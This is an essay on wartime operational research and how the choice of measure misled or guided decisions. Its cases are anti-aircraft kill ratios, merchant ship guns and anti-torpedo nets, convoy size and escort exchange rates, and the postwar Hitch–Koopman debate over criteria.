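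The German records seldom distinguished losses to gunfire from losses to fighters or accidents, so they could not be used to establish how many aircraft the guns had destroyed. British records were also sometimes unclear about which gunners deserved credit. Machine-gunners at searchlight sites claimed 23 aircraft in four months, but gunners at heavy batteries had helped shoot down some of these.

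An error in the kill count that grows with the intensity of the fighting can reverse the apparent trend. August 1940 has the best figure in the table, 232 rounds per aircraft, but the fighting that month was heavy. If the July claims were accurate and half the August ones were false, the true August figure was 464, and the shooting had become worse since July. The Army authority quoted in January 1941 thought the claims were too low, because gunners had destroyed many aircraft that nobody claimed. Some damaged bombers must have come down unseen in the sea. But he was reassuring the public during a bombing campaign, and the comparison with German records suggests that too many aircraft were claimed in the most important months.

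Blackett recalled after the war that uneven checking of claims had once produced a false result. Coastal batteries seemed to need only about half as many rounds per aircraft shot down as inland batteries. The analysts considered whether the coastal guns had better sites or whether radar worked better over the sea. Then they realised that the authorities allowed an inland claim only if searchers found the wreck, but could not check coastal claims this way because the wrecks would be under water. Gunners everywhere were claiming about twice as many aircraft as they destroyed, and the authorities reduced only the inland claims.

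Suppose an inland battery and a coastal battery each fire 40,000 rounds, destroy 10 aircraft and claim 20. Searchers find 10 wrecks inland, so the inland battery scores 4,000 rounds per aircraft. The coastal battery's claims can't be checked against wrecks, so it keeps all 20 and scores 2,000. A commander who trusted these numbers might copy the coastal battery's drill or send it the next radar set, even though the two batteries shot equally well. He could still compare the coastal battery with its own record in earlier months, provided its gunners had not changed how freely they claimed.

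### Deciding whether a U-boat had sunk

Aircrews attacking U-boats found kills even harder to confirm, because a boat disappeared whether it had sunk or escaped. In Britain, an Admiralty committee examined the evidence from each attack and graded the result from known sunk to no damage, with grades in between for probably sunk and several degrees of damage. Survivors or wreckage from inside the hull were strong evidence of a sinking, but oil and air bubbles were weak evidence because a damaged boat could leave both behind and still get home.

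A strict standard of this kind misses some real sinkings, but it is still useful for comparing tactics as long as the committee applies it evenly. The coastal batteries show the problem with a standard of proof that varies by place. A daylight attack, with a second aircraft or a ship nearby to pick up survivors, is easier to confirm than one made alone at night. An analyst who compared day and night attacks by confirmed sinkings would therefore partly be comparing how easy they were to confirm.

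Coastal Command could use photographs to measure the accuracy of an attack whether or not the U-boat sank. Cameras on the aircraft recorded where the depth charges hit the water, and analysts measured the distance from the U-boat. Previously they had relied on crews' estimates, made in the excitement of an attack. The photographs showed that crews tended to drop their charges too far ahead. Crews had been instructed to allow for the boat's forward movement, so the command changed the instructions.

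Measuring aim also made much better use of scarce data. Up to August 1941, only about 1 attack in 100 definitely sank a U-boat, so an analyst could learn almost nothing about tactics by counting the sinkings from a hundred attacks. A hundred usable photographs would have given a hundred miss distances, enough to reveal a consistent error in one direction. Miss distance is only a proxy, since a well-placed charge set to explode too deep does no harm, but it isolates the part of the attack that the crew controls.

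### What chance does to small counts

Even accurate counts can mislead when they are small. In Blackett's example from 1941, weapon A has two successes and weapon B has four. If the weapons are equally good and crews use them equally often, each success is as likely to go to one as to the other. The six successes can then fall in 64 equally likely ways, and B gets four or more in 22 of them, or 34 per cent. A gets four or more just as often, so equally good weapons would produce a gap at least this wide 69 per cent of the time. An officer who replaced weapon A because of this result could easily be reacting to a difference due to chance.

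Morse and Kimball gave an example that looks more convincing because the figures rise steadily. Over three months of anti-submarine flying, the hours flown per contact went from 520 to 583 to 667, an increase of 28 per cent.

| Month | Hours flown | Contacts | Hours per contact | Contacts expected at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 5 | 520 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 6 | 583 | 5.9 |
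| 3 | 4,000 | 6 | 667 | 6.7 |

To test whether the search was getting worse, they assumed that it was not. The whole period had 17 contacts in 10,100 hours, or one in about 595 hours, and the last column shows how many contacts each month should have had at that rate. The chi-squared test measures the overall discrepancy. For each month, the analyst squares the difference between actual and expected contacts and divides by the expected number, then adds up the monthly results. Here the total is only 0.17. If the search had not changed, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large about nine times in ten. One more contact in the third month would have lowered that month's figure to 571 hours per contact and ended the apparent trend.

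Douglas made an equally close comparison in his despatch, noting that in March 1941 night fighters claimed more bombers than the guns for the first time since the previous June. Fighters claimed 22 of the 43 night bombers the defences claimed that month, leaving at most 21 for the guns. If each bomber had been equally likely to fall to either, the fighters would have come out ahead half the time. Douglas had better grounds for regarding the fighter as the main killer from then on, because fighters with airborne radar kept up their results in the following months.

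The night figures for September 1940 were uncertain for the same reason. The typical chance variation in a Poisson distribution is the square root of the expected number, so a count of about nine aircraft is uncertain by about three either way. Allowing for less likely outcomes too, the guns' long-run average for that much firing could reasonably have been anywhere from 4 to 17 aircraft, or about 15,000 to 60,000 rounds per aircraft. The January figure of 4,000 is well outside that range.

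Morse and Kimball also discussed the common practice of testing shells by firing them until the first dud. If the dud came on the hundredth round, the testers would conclude that 1 shell in 100 was faulty. Morse and Kimball calculated that such an estimate could easily be nine times too high or nearly four times too low, and advised testers to continue until they had at least ten duds. Shooting down ten aircraft would have taken 300,000 rounds at the September rate, more than all the batteries in Britain fired that month. Even at 4,000 rounds per aircraft, a single battery would have needed to fire 40,000. Analysts could use rounds per aircraft to detect a large change across the whole command, but seldom to tell which of two batteries was better.

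### Bombers kept high or turned away

The guns were there to protect cities, factories and airfields, and shooting down bombers was one way of doing so. The 6th Division listed three others: gunfire broke up formations so that fighters could attack smaller groups, it spoiled the bombers' aim by making them swerve or climb, and the shell bursts showed patrolling fighters where the enemy was. Twice, when fighters were refuelling at Hornchurch, gunfire scattered the attackers and prevented damage to the buildings and aircraft. Shells that had any of these effects without destroying a bomber counted as wasted when the guns were judged by rounds per aircraft shot down.

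On 8 September 1940, fifteen German bombers flying in close formation approached a four-gun anti-aircraft site south of the Thames. The first salvo brought down the leading three, and the other twelve turned back and scattered their bombs over the countryside. The salvo used little more than one round per aircraft destroyed, an exceptionally good result, but the ratio leaves out the twelve bombers that the guns kept from reaching their target.

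The commander sometimes wanted the guns fired for their noise. After the Luftwaffe had met little opposition over London for three nights, the guns fired a continuous barrage. Pile admitted that it was not effective at destroying aircraft but said that "it bucked people up tremendously" (quoted by Spartacus Educational). It also seems to have driven the bombers higher and turned some of them back. The barrage raised the number of rounds fired per aircraft shot down in September, so a commander trying to improve that ratio would have stopped it first.

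Observers could estimate bombing height, and the Army authority of January 1941 treated it as evidence of success. According to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Anti-Aircraft Guns* (1941), he said that the Germans often bombed from over 20,000 feet, and that this was a tribute to the guns. He argued that the number of aircraft shot down could not show how well the guns were doing, yet in the same statement he announced that they now needed only a third as much ammunition per aircraft as early in the war. Despite this inconsistency, his argument against relying on the count has merit. A shell takes longer to reach a higher aircraft, which gives the target more time to move away from the predicted point, so guns that drive bombers higher are likely to need more rounds for each one they hit.

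If guns turn bombers away, a smaller share should also reach the target. On the night of 14 November 1940, the Germans sent 509 aircraft to bomb Coventry and 449 did so, according to the official history's chapter *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*. Gunfire brought down one bomber on the way, and gunners at Birmingham claimed another. The chapter suggests that the defences may have deterred a substantial part of the 60 that failed to attack the city. But bombers also turn back with engine trouble or lose their way, so working out how many the guns deterred would require a count of such failures on an undefended route. The 449 that did attack still devastated the city centre.

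The ammunition planners had met the same difficulty. They expected each gun to fire less as the defences grew, because more guns would drive off more raids, but they called the size of this effect conjectural. Douglas, who was more confident, wrote that the value of guns and balloons should not be measured "solely, or even mainly" by the enemy's casualties. He argued that without the guns to keep the bombers high, night fighters would rarely have intercepted any, because radar worked badly at low altitudes. If he was right, some of the kills that the fighters claimed in the spring of 1941 depended on gunfire that kept bombers high without hitting them.

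Yet Douglas judged fighters differently, saying in 1940 that he would rather shoot down fifty bombers after they had bombed their target than ten before they reached it. This was defensible because a bomber that turns away can return the next night. The argument favours the kill count when the defender expects a long campaign and can withstand the damage in the meantime. When a single raid could wreck an irreplaceable factory, the defender has more reason to count the bombers that get through.

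## Guns and torpedo nets on merchant ships

Merchant ships carried anti-aircraft guns too, and people first judged them, like the guns on land, by how many aircraft they shot down. The dispute over whether these guns were worth having is the best-known wartime case of a wrong measure. The Allies also hung nets around some merchant ships to stop torpedoes. Analysts judged the nets by the right measure, ships saved, and concluded that the nets cost more than they were worth.

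### The argument over the guns

Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious remedy was to put anti-aircraft guns and gunners on board, and the authorities did this for some ships. But the programme was expensive, other users wanted the same guns, and a single gun with a hastily trained crew had little chance of hitting an aircraft. Merchant crews, however, felt safer with a gun. According to Morse and Kimball, the argument over the guns lasted nearly a year.

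Some ships were very lightly armed. Rose (2024), in *The Army's Defence of Merchant Shipping 1939-45*, describes two-man Army teams who each brought one machine gun, often a First World War Lewis gun, aboard small coastal vessels. They carried it in a wooden box, with four full magazines and 1,000 more rounds. The gunner had to aim ahead of the aircraft and correct his aim by watching his tracer bullets.

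Parliament also counted aircraft. In February 1941 the MP Malcolm MacMillan asked the First Lord of the Admiralty how many enemy planes merchant ships had destroyed since the war began. The answer, printed in the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1941), was 26, with 15 more probably destroyed and 70 damaged. MacMillan did not ask how many attacks the ships had faced or how many ships had survived them, and the minister did not say, so nobody could tell from the answer whether the guns were doing well.

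Analysts examined the records and found that ships had shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. If the same rate applied to the ships in the minister's answer, 26 aircraft destroyed would mean about 650 attacks. Morse and Kimball called 4 per cent a poor showing, and it seemed to be decisive evidence against the guns.

Even as a measure of aircraft destroyed, the 4 per cent figure was hard to judge without a standard of comparison. A crew that ran a 4 per cent risk in every attack would have an even chance of surviving 17 attacks. An air force might find that rate of loss hard to bear, although a ship's captain would see 24 out of 25 attackers fly away.

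### What the guns were for

The analysts then reconsidered the measure. The guns were there to protect the ships, so the useful question was whether a ship that fired was less likely to be damaged than one that had no gun or did not use it. As on land, gunfire could help by spoiling a pilot's aim.

According to the records, low-level bombing was considerably less accurate when the ship fired, and the ship was more likely to escape. The same was true of dive-bombing. Morse and Kimball report that gunfire more than halved the chance of sinking, and that this settled the argument in favour of the guns.

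The analysts' test was to ask what the equipment was for. For merchant ships the answer was fairly clear. *Defense Installations on Merchant Ships*, a US Navy history, states that the ships' main duty was to carry men and material, and that the Navy never intended them to seek out the enemy. Shooting down an aircraft was useful mainly because it might save the ship.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite way, when guns destroy many aircraft but do little to protect ships. According to the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary*, guns on the ships at Pearl Harbor shot down an estimated 43 Japanese aircraft but were of little help in protecting the ships, which were at anchor and had many guns unmanned. That is more aircraft in one morning than British merchant ships had certainly destroyed in the first 17 months of the war.

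*Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness*, a later paper for military planners, applied this test to air defence in general. It compared the usual measures with whether the defence accomplished its mission, and gave examples of those measures leading to wrong conclusions.

### Whether the gunfire saved the ships

Changing the measure was right, but the evidence that gunfire caused the difference in sinkings is weaker. Nobody chose at random which ships would fire, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their survival.

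Warning is probably the most serious problem. A crew that sees an aircraft early has time to man the gun, and the captain has time to turn the ship. A surprised ship has time for neither, and the pilot gets an undisturbed approach. Suppose, as an invented example, that gunfire has no effect, and that ships sink in 10 of 100 attacks when they have warning and in 30 of 100 when they are surprised. If most ships with warning fire and most surprised ships don't, the ships that fire will sink less often than those that don't, even though gunfire makes no difference.

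| | Ships that fired | Of these, sunk | Ships that did not fire | Of these, sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Surprised | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| All | 110 | 15 (14%) | 90 | 25 (28%) |

Ships that fire sink half as often as ships that don't, even though the guns have no effect. An analyst who had only the bottom row would credit the guns with the kind of improvement Morse and Kimball reported.

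Ships also differed in size, route and equipment. Rose writes that armament depended on availability, the ship's size and its destination, with ships bound for north Russia the most heavily armed. A large ship may survive a bomb that would sink a coaster, which would make the guns look more effective than they were. A dangerous route would have the opposite effect, because the best-armed ships would also face the most determined attacks. Some ships flew barrage balloons or kites to keep aircraft from coming in low, and if these ships also had more guns, the guns would seem to provide protection that came from the balloons or kites.

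The place of attack could also matter. Under one British scheme in 1940, soldiers brought machine guns aboard coastal ships before departure and took them away at the end of the voyage. This left the ships defenceless in British harbours, where they also could not manoeuvre, until the Army provided 2,000 gunners for ships in port. Including attacks in harbour would have added many stationary ships to the group that did not fire.

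The analysts dealt with one difference by examining low-level attacks and dive-bombing separately. They also had evidence about how guns might protect a ship, since bombing was less accurate when ships fired. The lower accuracy makes it less likely that sturdier ships explain the result, but it doesn't rule out surprise, because a pilot who has surprised a ship can also aim better.

It would have been better to compare all ships with guns to all ships without them, whether or not the armed ships fired. This was closer to the decision the authorities faced, since they could choose which ships to arm but not which ones an aircraft would surprise. The shortage of guns could have provided fair comparisons, such as between two similar ships that left the same port in the same month, when only one received a gun because there was only one in store. Analysts would have needed each ship's size, route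 and armament, the warning it had, the type of attack and the number of bombs. Attacks in which a gun jammed would also have been informative, because those crews had seen the aircraft and tried to fire.

Morse and Kimball do not name the analysts or their report, so it is hard to know how many of these checks the analysts made. Even so, the guns probably helped. Rose reports a claim that even rockets trailing steel cables led German pilots to give up attacks at masthead height. It is less certain that the guns helped by a factor of two.

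### Nets that worked about as well as expected

The anti-torpedo nets hung from booms that the crew swung out from the sides of the ship. Engineers estimated their value before there was much experience of using them. The nets could stop about 85 per cent of the Germans' electric torpedoes but only 20 per cent of the faster type driven by compressed air. U-boats carried roughly 60 per cent electric torpedoes and 40 per cent air-driven ones, so the nets should have stopped

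0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 20% = 59%

of the torpedoes that reached them. They covered only about three-quarters of the ship, which reduced the protection to 44 per cent.

This was a strong argument for nets, and despite some opposition the Allies fitted them to 590 ships. By 1 January 1944, U-boats had torpedoed 25 of these ships. *Safety of Independent Shipping* gives the results.

| Nets when attacked | Sunk | Damaged | Unharmed | Total |
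|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use | 9 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| In use | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Not known | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the ships without nets in use sank. At that rate, 7½ of the 10 ships with nets in use would have sunk, but only 4 did. Morse and Kimball therefore credited the nets with saving 3½ ships and their cargoes.

The fall from 7½ to 4 is a reduction of 47 per cent, very close to the engineers' 44 per cent, so the nets apparently worked about as well as their designers had expected. The agreement is partly luck, because with so few ships the result could easily have been different. Even if the nets had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in nine. The estimate also depends on three ships for which nobody knew whether the nets were in use. The number saved falls to 2¾ if all three had their nets out and rises to 4 if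 none did.

The comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the gun study. Many of the ships were in convoy and put their nets out only when attack seemed likely. Bad weather sometimes kept the nets in, and rough seas could also make a damaged ship more likely to sink, which would exaggerate the benefit of the nets. But a net might catch a torpedo without an explosion or any report of an attack, so the table could be missing some successes.

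### Adding the cost

The gun study showed that people were counting the wrong result. The net study already had a suitable one, ships saved, and compared it with the cost. The nets had saved 3½ ships with their cargoes, but fitting them to the 590 ships had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, before any spending on maintenance. The analysts therefore recommended fitting no more.

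The engineers' 44 per cent applied only to ships that U-boats attacked with the nets out, and there were ten of these among 590. For a set of nets to pay for itself, the following has to be true:

chance of attack with nets out × fall in the chance of sinking > cost of nets / value of ship and cargo

The chance of attack was 10 in 590, or 1.7 per cent. The nets lowered an attacked ship's chance of sinking by 35 percentage points, from 75 to 40 per cent, so each set saved an average of 0.6 per cent of a ship. Each set cost twice as much, about 1.2 per cent of the value of a ship and cargo. Even perfect nets would have saved only 7½ of the ten ships attacked, barely enough to cover the initial cost.

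Leaving the nets stowed greatly reduced the number of ships saved. If all 25 ships had been using them, the same 35-point fall would have saved almost nine ships, more than the seven needed. But using the nets more often would have required more fuel and made voyages longer.

Morse and Kimball wrote that the guns more than paid for themselves if they reduced the chance of sinking by a factor of more than two, but the nets reduced it by a factor of 1.9 and did not pay. Halving the chance of sinking is worth much more to a ship that expects several attacks than to one that will probably never face any. Aircraft attacked Mediterranean shipping often enough that the guns may well have been worthwhile, but Morse and Kimball do not give a cost for the guns or say how often an armed ship came under attack. They also don't consider what the guns could have done elsewhere. In the United States, a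 ship's defensive equipment, including guns, cost about $200,000 or more, according to *Defense Installations on Merchant Ships*, and early in the war the Navy had to send ships out insufficiently armed because the equipment did not yet exist.

The timing of the net study also affected its result, because it counted the whole initial cost but only the ships saved so far. By the end of the war about 700 ships had nets, and 21 had come under torpedo attack with the nets out, of which 15 survived. At the earlier loss rate of 75 per cent, about 16 of the 21 would have sunk without nets, so the nets saved about 10. At the same price per set, 700 sets would have cost the equivalent of about 8 ships. On these figures the programme slightly more than recovered its initial cost, though perhaps not its running costs. The recommendation to stop could still have been right, because a ship fitted in 1944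 had less time to benefit before the war ended.

### Whether money was the right unit

Morse and Kimball warned, in discussing bombing, that a ship's price may be very different from its value to a nation at war. When ships are scarce, a government that loses one cannot simply buy another, and the cargo may be needed immediately. The nets had cost twice the price of the ships they saved, so a commander who valued a ship and its cargo at more than twice their price would have concluded that the nets were worth their initial cost. He would also have needed to revalue the nets, since steel and dockyard labour were scarce too. The calculation also left out the lives of the crews.

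The reappraisal considered time, cargo space and manpower as well as dollars, but Morse and Kimball give a result only for dollars. The loss of time could have been large. *Safety of Independent Shipping* gives the loss of speed as about 17 per cent with the nets out. If the 590 ships had used their nets for one-twentieth of their time at sea, the lost speed would have reduced the fleet's carrying capacity by as much as removing five ships.

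Fitting equipment could also keep a ship in port. In 1941 the US Navy and the Maritime Commission, the government's merchant shipping agency, argued over how to install degaussing coils, the electric coils that protected ships from magnetic mines. The Navy wanted each ship to stop for a complete installation, while the Commission preferred to install the coils in stages as the ship loaded and unloaded. The Commission asked whether the Navy would pay owners for lost time, and the Navy refused. In May 1942 the authorities decided to leave out some of the coils, which saved time, money and material. Analysts could have measured such delays in ship-days, and some later compared other kinds of loss by the time needed to replace them.

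Slower ships were also easier to attack. A U-boat that sighted a ship slower than about 14 knots could follow it on the surface, get ahead and attack after dark, which it could not do to a faster ship. Among ships sailing alone, slow ones sank about ten times as often as faster ones for the same exposure to U-boats. When nets cut a ship's speed from 14 knots to 11½, the lost speed multiplied its danger by about 3½. The nets halved the risk once a U-boat fired, but the ship was still about 1¾ times as likely to sink as one without nets. A 10-knot ship was already slow enough to catch, so dropping to about 8 knots added little danger, and *Safety of Independent Shipping* called nets "most desirable" for such ships in submarine waters.

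Morse and Kimball presented the nets as a simple case of equipment that was not worth its cost. For ships sailing alone, however, the value of nets depended on speed. A fast ship would have been safer without them even if they had cost nothing, while a slow ship on a dangerous route might have justified the expense.

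## Exchange rates, convoys and the choice of criterion

Guns and nets could save ships, but fighters and escort vessels also destroyed enemy forces, so analysts needed a measure that covered losses on both sides. The exchange rate is enemy losses divided by own losses. Morse and Kimball thought it useful in every form of warfare, because a commander who knows it can estimate the losses from an operation and weigh them against the benefits.

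### Ten fighters for one

In the Pacific in 1943 and 1944, US Navy fighters destroyed about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. A commander who wanted to maintain that rate needed to know what caused it.

Superior numbers probably do not explain the American exchange rate in the Pacific. If every aircraft in an air battle can fire at every opponent, each side's losses rise with the number of enemies shooting at it. A side that outnumbers its opponent two to one then has twice the exchange rate it would have at equal numbers, even if the two sides are equally skilled. If the battle breaks up into duels, both sides' losses depend on the number of duels, and the exchange rate is the same in large and small battles. The Pacific records looked more like duels, because the rate hardly changed with the size of the forces.

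The Americans also had longer training, more combat experience and better aircraft. British analysts found that a pilot's risk of being shot down fell by about two-thirds between his first combat and his sixth. Some of that fall may be due to selection, since the weakest pilots were less likely to survive to a sixth combat. The Spitfire 9 was about 40 knots faster than the Spitfire 5 and had about twice the exchange rate against the Germans.

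The advantages of better aircraft and better pilots multiply. An exchange rate of 10 could come from aircraft that double the rate and pilots who raise it fivefold, or the reverse. An admiral choosing between faster fighters and longer training could not tell from that figure which to choose. He would have needed to compare equally experienced pilots in different aircraft, or differently trained pilots in the same aircraft. Morse and Kimball wrote that nobody had yet studied the effects of training thoroughly enough to put a number on them.

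They also do not say where the figure for Japanese losses came from. If it came from pilots' claims, and the pilots claimed twice as many aircraft as they destroyed, as British gunners did, the true rate was about 5.

### The square of the escorts

A convoy battle involved three kinds of vessel: merchant ships, the escorts protecting them, and U-boats, which by 1941 were gathering in groups called wolf packs to attack together. Morse and Kimball's group sorted the attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942 by the number of each. They found two approximate rules, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

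merchant ships sunk per attack ∝ U-boats / escorts

U-boats sunk per attack ∝ U-boats × escorts

The exchange rate is U-boats sunk divided by merchant ships sunk:

exchange rate ∝ (U-boats × escorts) / (U-boats / escorts) = escorts²

The exchange rate, U-boats lost per ship sunk, does not depend on the size of the pack. It rises with the square of the number of escorts, because escorts both save ships and sink U-boats. Suppose a pack attacks a convoy with five escorts, sinks four ships and loses one U-boat, an exchange rate of ¼. Against ten escorts, the same pack should sink two ships and lose two U-boats, a rate of 1, which is four times as high.

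The data support this rule only roughly. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, gives figures for the same ocean and years. In the table below, the inverse rule is 4 divided by the number of escorts, which is about the best fit an inverse rule can give. The straight line comes from the chapter, and on it a U-boat sinks 1.2 ships when there are no escorts and 0.075 fewer for each escort.

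| Average escorts | Pack attacks | Ships sunk per U-boat in the pack | Inverse rule | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 22 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 6.7 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 11.1 | 75 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The straight line fits better, and it changes the estimated value of an extra escort. Going from three escorts to six reduces merchant ship losses by 23 per cent, while going from six to twelve reduces them by 60 per cent. If the number of U-boats sunk doubles each time, the exchange rate rises 2.6 times in the first case and 5 times in the second. Fourfold is a reasonable average over this range, but it could badly mislead an admiral deciding which convoy should get three more escorts. The straight line cannot hold everywhere either, since it implies that 16 escorts would give complete protection, which is doubtful according to the chapter.

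Morse and Kimball warned that the inverse rule failed for convoys with a single escort, and that neither rule held for very large or very small forces. They also warned that sorting the attacks by number of escorts had partly sorted them by pack size, which made the results erratic. Navies tended to provide more escorts where the danger was greatest, so the records may understate what escorts achieved.

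The exchange rate also omits the most successful convoys. Routing a convoy around a known group of U-boats could bring every ship home without a fight, but a crossing with no losses on either side does not change the exchange rate.

### Losses per attack and losses per crossing

The analysts used the same records to work out how large a convoy should be, but only after they had changed the measure. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* lists 42 pack attacks by convoy size. The last column below gives the number of ships sunk divided by the number in the convoy.

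| Ships in convoy | Pack attacks | Ships sunk per attack | Share of the convoy sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1 | 7.0 | 64% |
| 15–24 | 8 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 9.0 | 14% |

The right way to compare convoy sizes was by the share of all ships crossing the ocean that were lost. Losing five ships out of 50 is much better than losing five out of 20. Large convoys look no better than small ones when judged by ships sunk per attack, and the largest look worst. Morse and Kimball wrote that someone might "thoughtlessly conclude" from such figures that large convoys would not help.

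That share also depends on how often U-boats attack. If they found large convoys much more easily, the advantage could disappear. A second study therefore followed 114 convoys across the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, including those that were not attacked. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each, and those of 30 to 49 and 50 to 69 ships lost an average of 1.0. Convoys in all three groups averaged between six and seven escorts.

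Suppose 180 ships have to cross, and a convoy loses about one ship whether it has 20 ships or 60. Nine convoys of 20 would lose about nine ships, or 5 per cent, while three convoys of 60 would lose about three, or 1.7 per cent.

The study left out stragglers, the ships that had fallen behind. It counted 160 sinkings in all, of which one per convoy would account for only about 110, so perhaps 50 of the ships sunk were stragglers. If many more ships had straggled from large convoys, the comparison would be too favourable to them. According to the chapter, this effect was small, probably because most stragglers had engine trouble, which doesn't depend on convoy size.

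There is a physical reason why the loss per attack stopped growing. A convoy sailed in parallel columns, and a torpedo fired from the side could run through only the nearest three or four before it stopped. The chapter puts the chance of hitting a 140-yard ship in each column at 140/800, so the chance of a hit somewhere in three columns is

1 − (1 − 140/800)³ = 44%

Adding a tenth column does not change this. In small convoys, which have fewer columns, losses do grow with size. American submarines sank 0.23 ships per encounter with a single Japanese ship and 1.07 per encounter with a ten-ship convoy. But each ship's risk still fell by more than half, from 23 to 11 per cent.

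According to the chapter, the losses were too few for "unquestionable statistical significance". The case for large convoys was still strong, because several sets of records agreed and the torpedo calculation explained them. The authorities enlarged the convoys, which also gave each one more escorts. Morse and Kimball report that the benefit was much greater than predicted, because the exchange rate became so bad for the Germans that the U-boats left the North Atlantic routes. Anti-submarine warfare and codebreaking were also advancing, and Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, notes that most accounts attribute the U-boats' defeat to these advances. Watts also argues that totals of ships and U-boats sunk give little insight into why the Allies won.

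### Cargo delivered

The share of ships lost was a better measure than losses per attack, but the objective was to deliver cargo, and convoys delivered it slowly. In a sample of American coastal shipping from June 1943, convoyed ships spent 43 per cent of their time in port, nearly half of it waiting for a convoy to form. They also had to sail at the convoy's speed. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* calculates that they carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried by sailing alone.

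Ships sailing alone were sunk at a higher rate, which the chapter assumed to be 20 per cent for each month at sea, compared with 4 per cent in convoy. After about three months, so many of the independent ships would have sunk that the convoyed fleet would be carrying more each month. The convoyed fleet's total cargo delivered would catch up after six or seven months. By this measure, the better system depends on how long the war will last, which nobody could learn from records of past attacks. The calculation also gives no weight to the sailors' lives.

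The case for very large convoys is also weaker when cargo is counted. In one of the chapter's examples, ten ships and one escort become ready each day, and the navy can send them in convoys of 30 or 90 ships. A ship in the larger convoy runs about a tenth of the risk it would run in the smaller one. Size alone would reduce the risk only to 56 per cent of that level, and the rest of the reduction comes from more escorts and aircraft with each convoy. But crowding could lengthen the stay in port from 15 days to 20. With 10 days at sea, the full cycle would then take 30 days instead of 25, and each ship would carry a sixth less cargo over time (the chapter gives a fifth).

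The rate of loss determines whether the exchange is worthwhile. Slow Atlantic convoys lost about 4 per cent of their ships on each crossing from August 1942 to January 1943. If the 30-ship convoys lost ships at that rate, the 90-ship convoys lost a tenth as many, and nobody built replacements, the larger convoys would have delivered more cargo in total than the smaller ones after about eight months. At a third of that loss rate, it would have taken about two years.

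### The criterion problem

After the war, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that analysts were choosing their measures carelessly. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, wrote that analysts usually took the first plausible measure that came to mind. If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or let a commander do so. Hitch argued that an exact calculation with the wrong criterion answered the wrong question. He added that economics was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore the choice of criteria, in a passage that *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quotes.

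The criterion problem is how to choose, for a small decision, a test of success that agrees with the larger aim. It arises because nobody can decide everything at once. *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), an elaboration of Hitch's paper, explained that large organisations divide decisions among departments, and each department then improves its own part by its own test. McKean thought this sub-optimization was unavoidable. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense may reduce the firm's profit, because it will turn down profitable sales that have higher selling expenses.

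McKean proposed that the department use the test top management would use if it reviewed the same decision. This means counting harms and benefits to other departments. In the convoy case, an escort commander who wants the safest possible crossing has reason to prefer 90-ship convoys, but these congest the ports and delay supplies to the armies overseas.

Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who had worked on search theory in Morse's wartime group, also criticised how analysts chose measures. In an address to American analysts, *Fallacies in Operations Research* (1956), he discussed errors in choosing "figures of merit", meaning the results to count, and "measures of effort". One example was a formation of anti-submarine ships, which can hunt submarines or keep them away from other ships. For the defensive use, he suggested measuring the probability that the formation stops submarines from getting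 through.

Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, agreed with most of the address but attacked this measure. A navy could probably minimise penetrations by keeping all its ships in harbour. With that option ruled out, the measure would favour very dense screens, leaving enough escorts for only a few convoys. Hitch thought the higher aim was the flow of war shipping. He also thought analysts should distrust any criterion that needs one restriction after another to prevent absurd results.

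The objection is decisive if the analyst is also deciding how many convoys sail, but it has little force if the ships are already at sea with six escorts and the only question is where to station them. Hitch accepted that the measure might suit some narrow problems of this kind. An analyst therefore has to know what the commander can change before judging whether a measure is safe.

Hitch and Koopman also disagreed about measuring effort in money. Koopman blamed the practice for some of the most glaring fallacies. Hitch guessed that analysts went wrong even more often by avoiding money, because scientists preferred physical units such as tons of steel or man-hours, even when these were unsuitable. But he agreed that money was irrelevant to all of Koopman's examples.

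Hitch disagreed more deeply with Morse and Kimball over who should choose the measure. Morse and Kimball wanted the analyst to try several measures and the commander to help decide among them. Hitch considered this an evasion. He thought the commander understood the implications of each measure even less well than the analyst, and would only be confused by several plausible but conflicting answers. Yet in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), Hitch had conceded that there is frequently no single right criterion, because decision-makers differ in their values and in what they expect of the future. The analyst can then say only that different systems are best for different purposes. That is close to what Morse and Kimball recommended, although Hitch expected the analyst to work much harder before concluding this.

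### How a ratio can favour a small operation

The exchange rate, sightings per hour and rounds per aircraft are all ratios. McKean distrusted ratios as tests for choosing between operations because they ignore scale. Suppose a navy can carry out either of two operations against an enemy fleet of 100 ships.

| | Enemy ships sunk | Own ships lost | Exchange rate | Sunk minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
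| Small raid | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Large attack | 60 | 12 | 5 | 48 |

The raid has twice the exchange rate, but it leaves the enemy with 90 ships. The large attack sinks 50 more enemy ships and loses 11 more of the navy's own. It is the better choice if sinking an enemy ship is worth more than about a fifth of one of the navy's ships. A commander who wanted only a high exchange rate would stay in port unless success was nearly certain.

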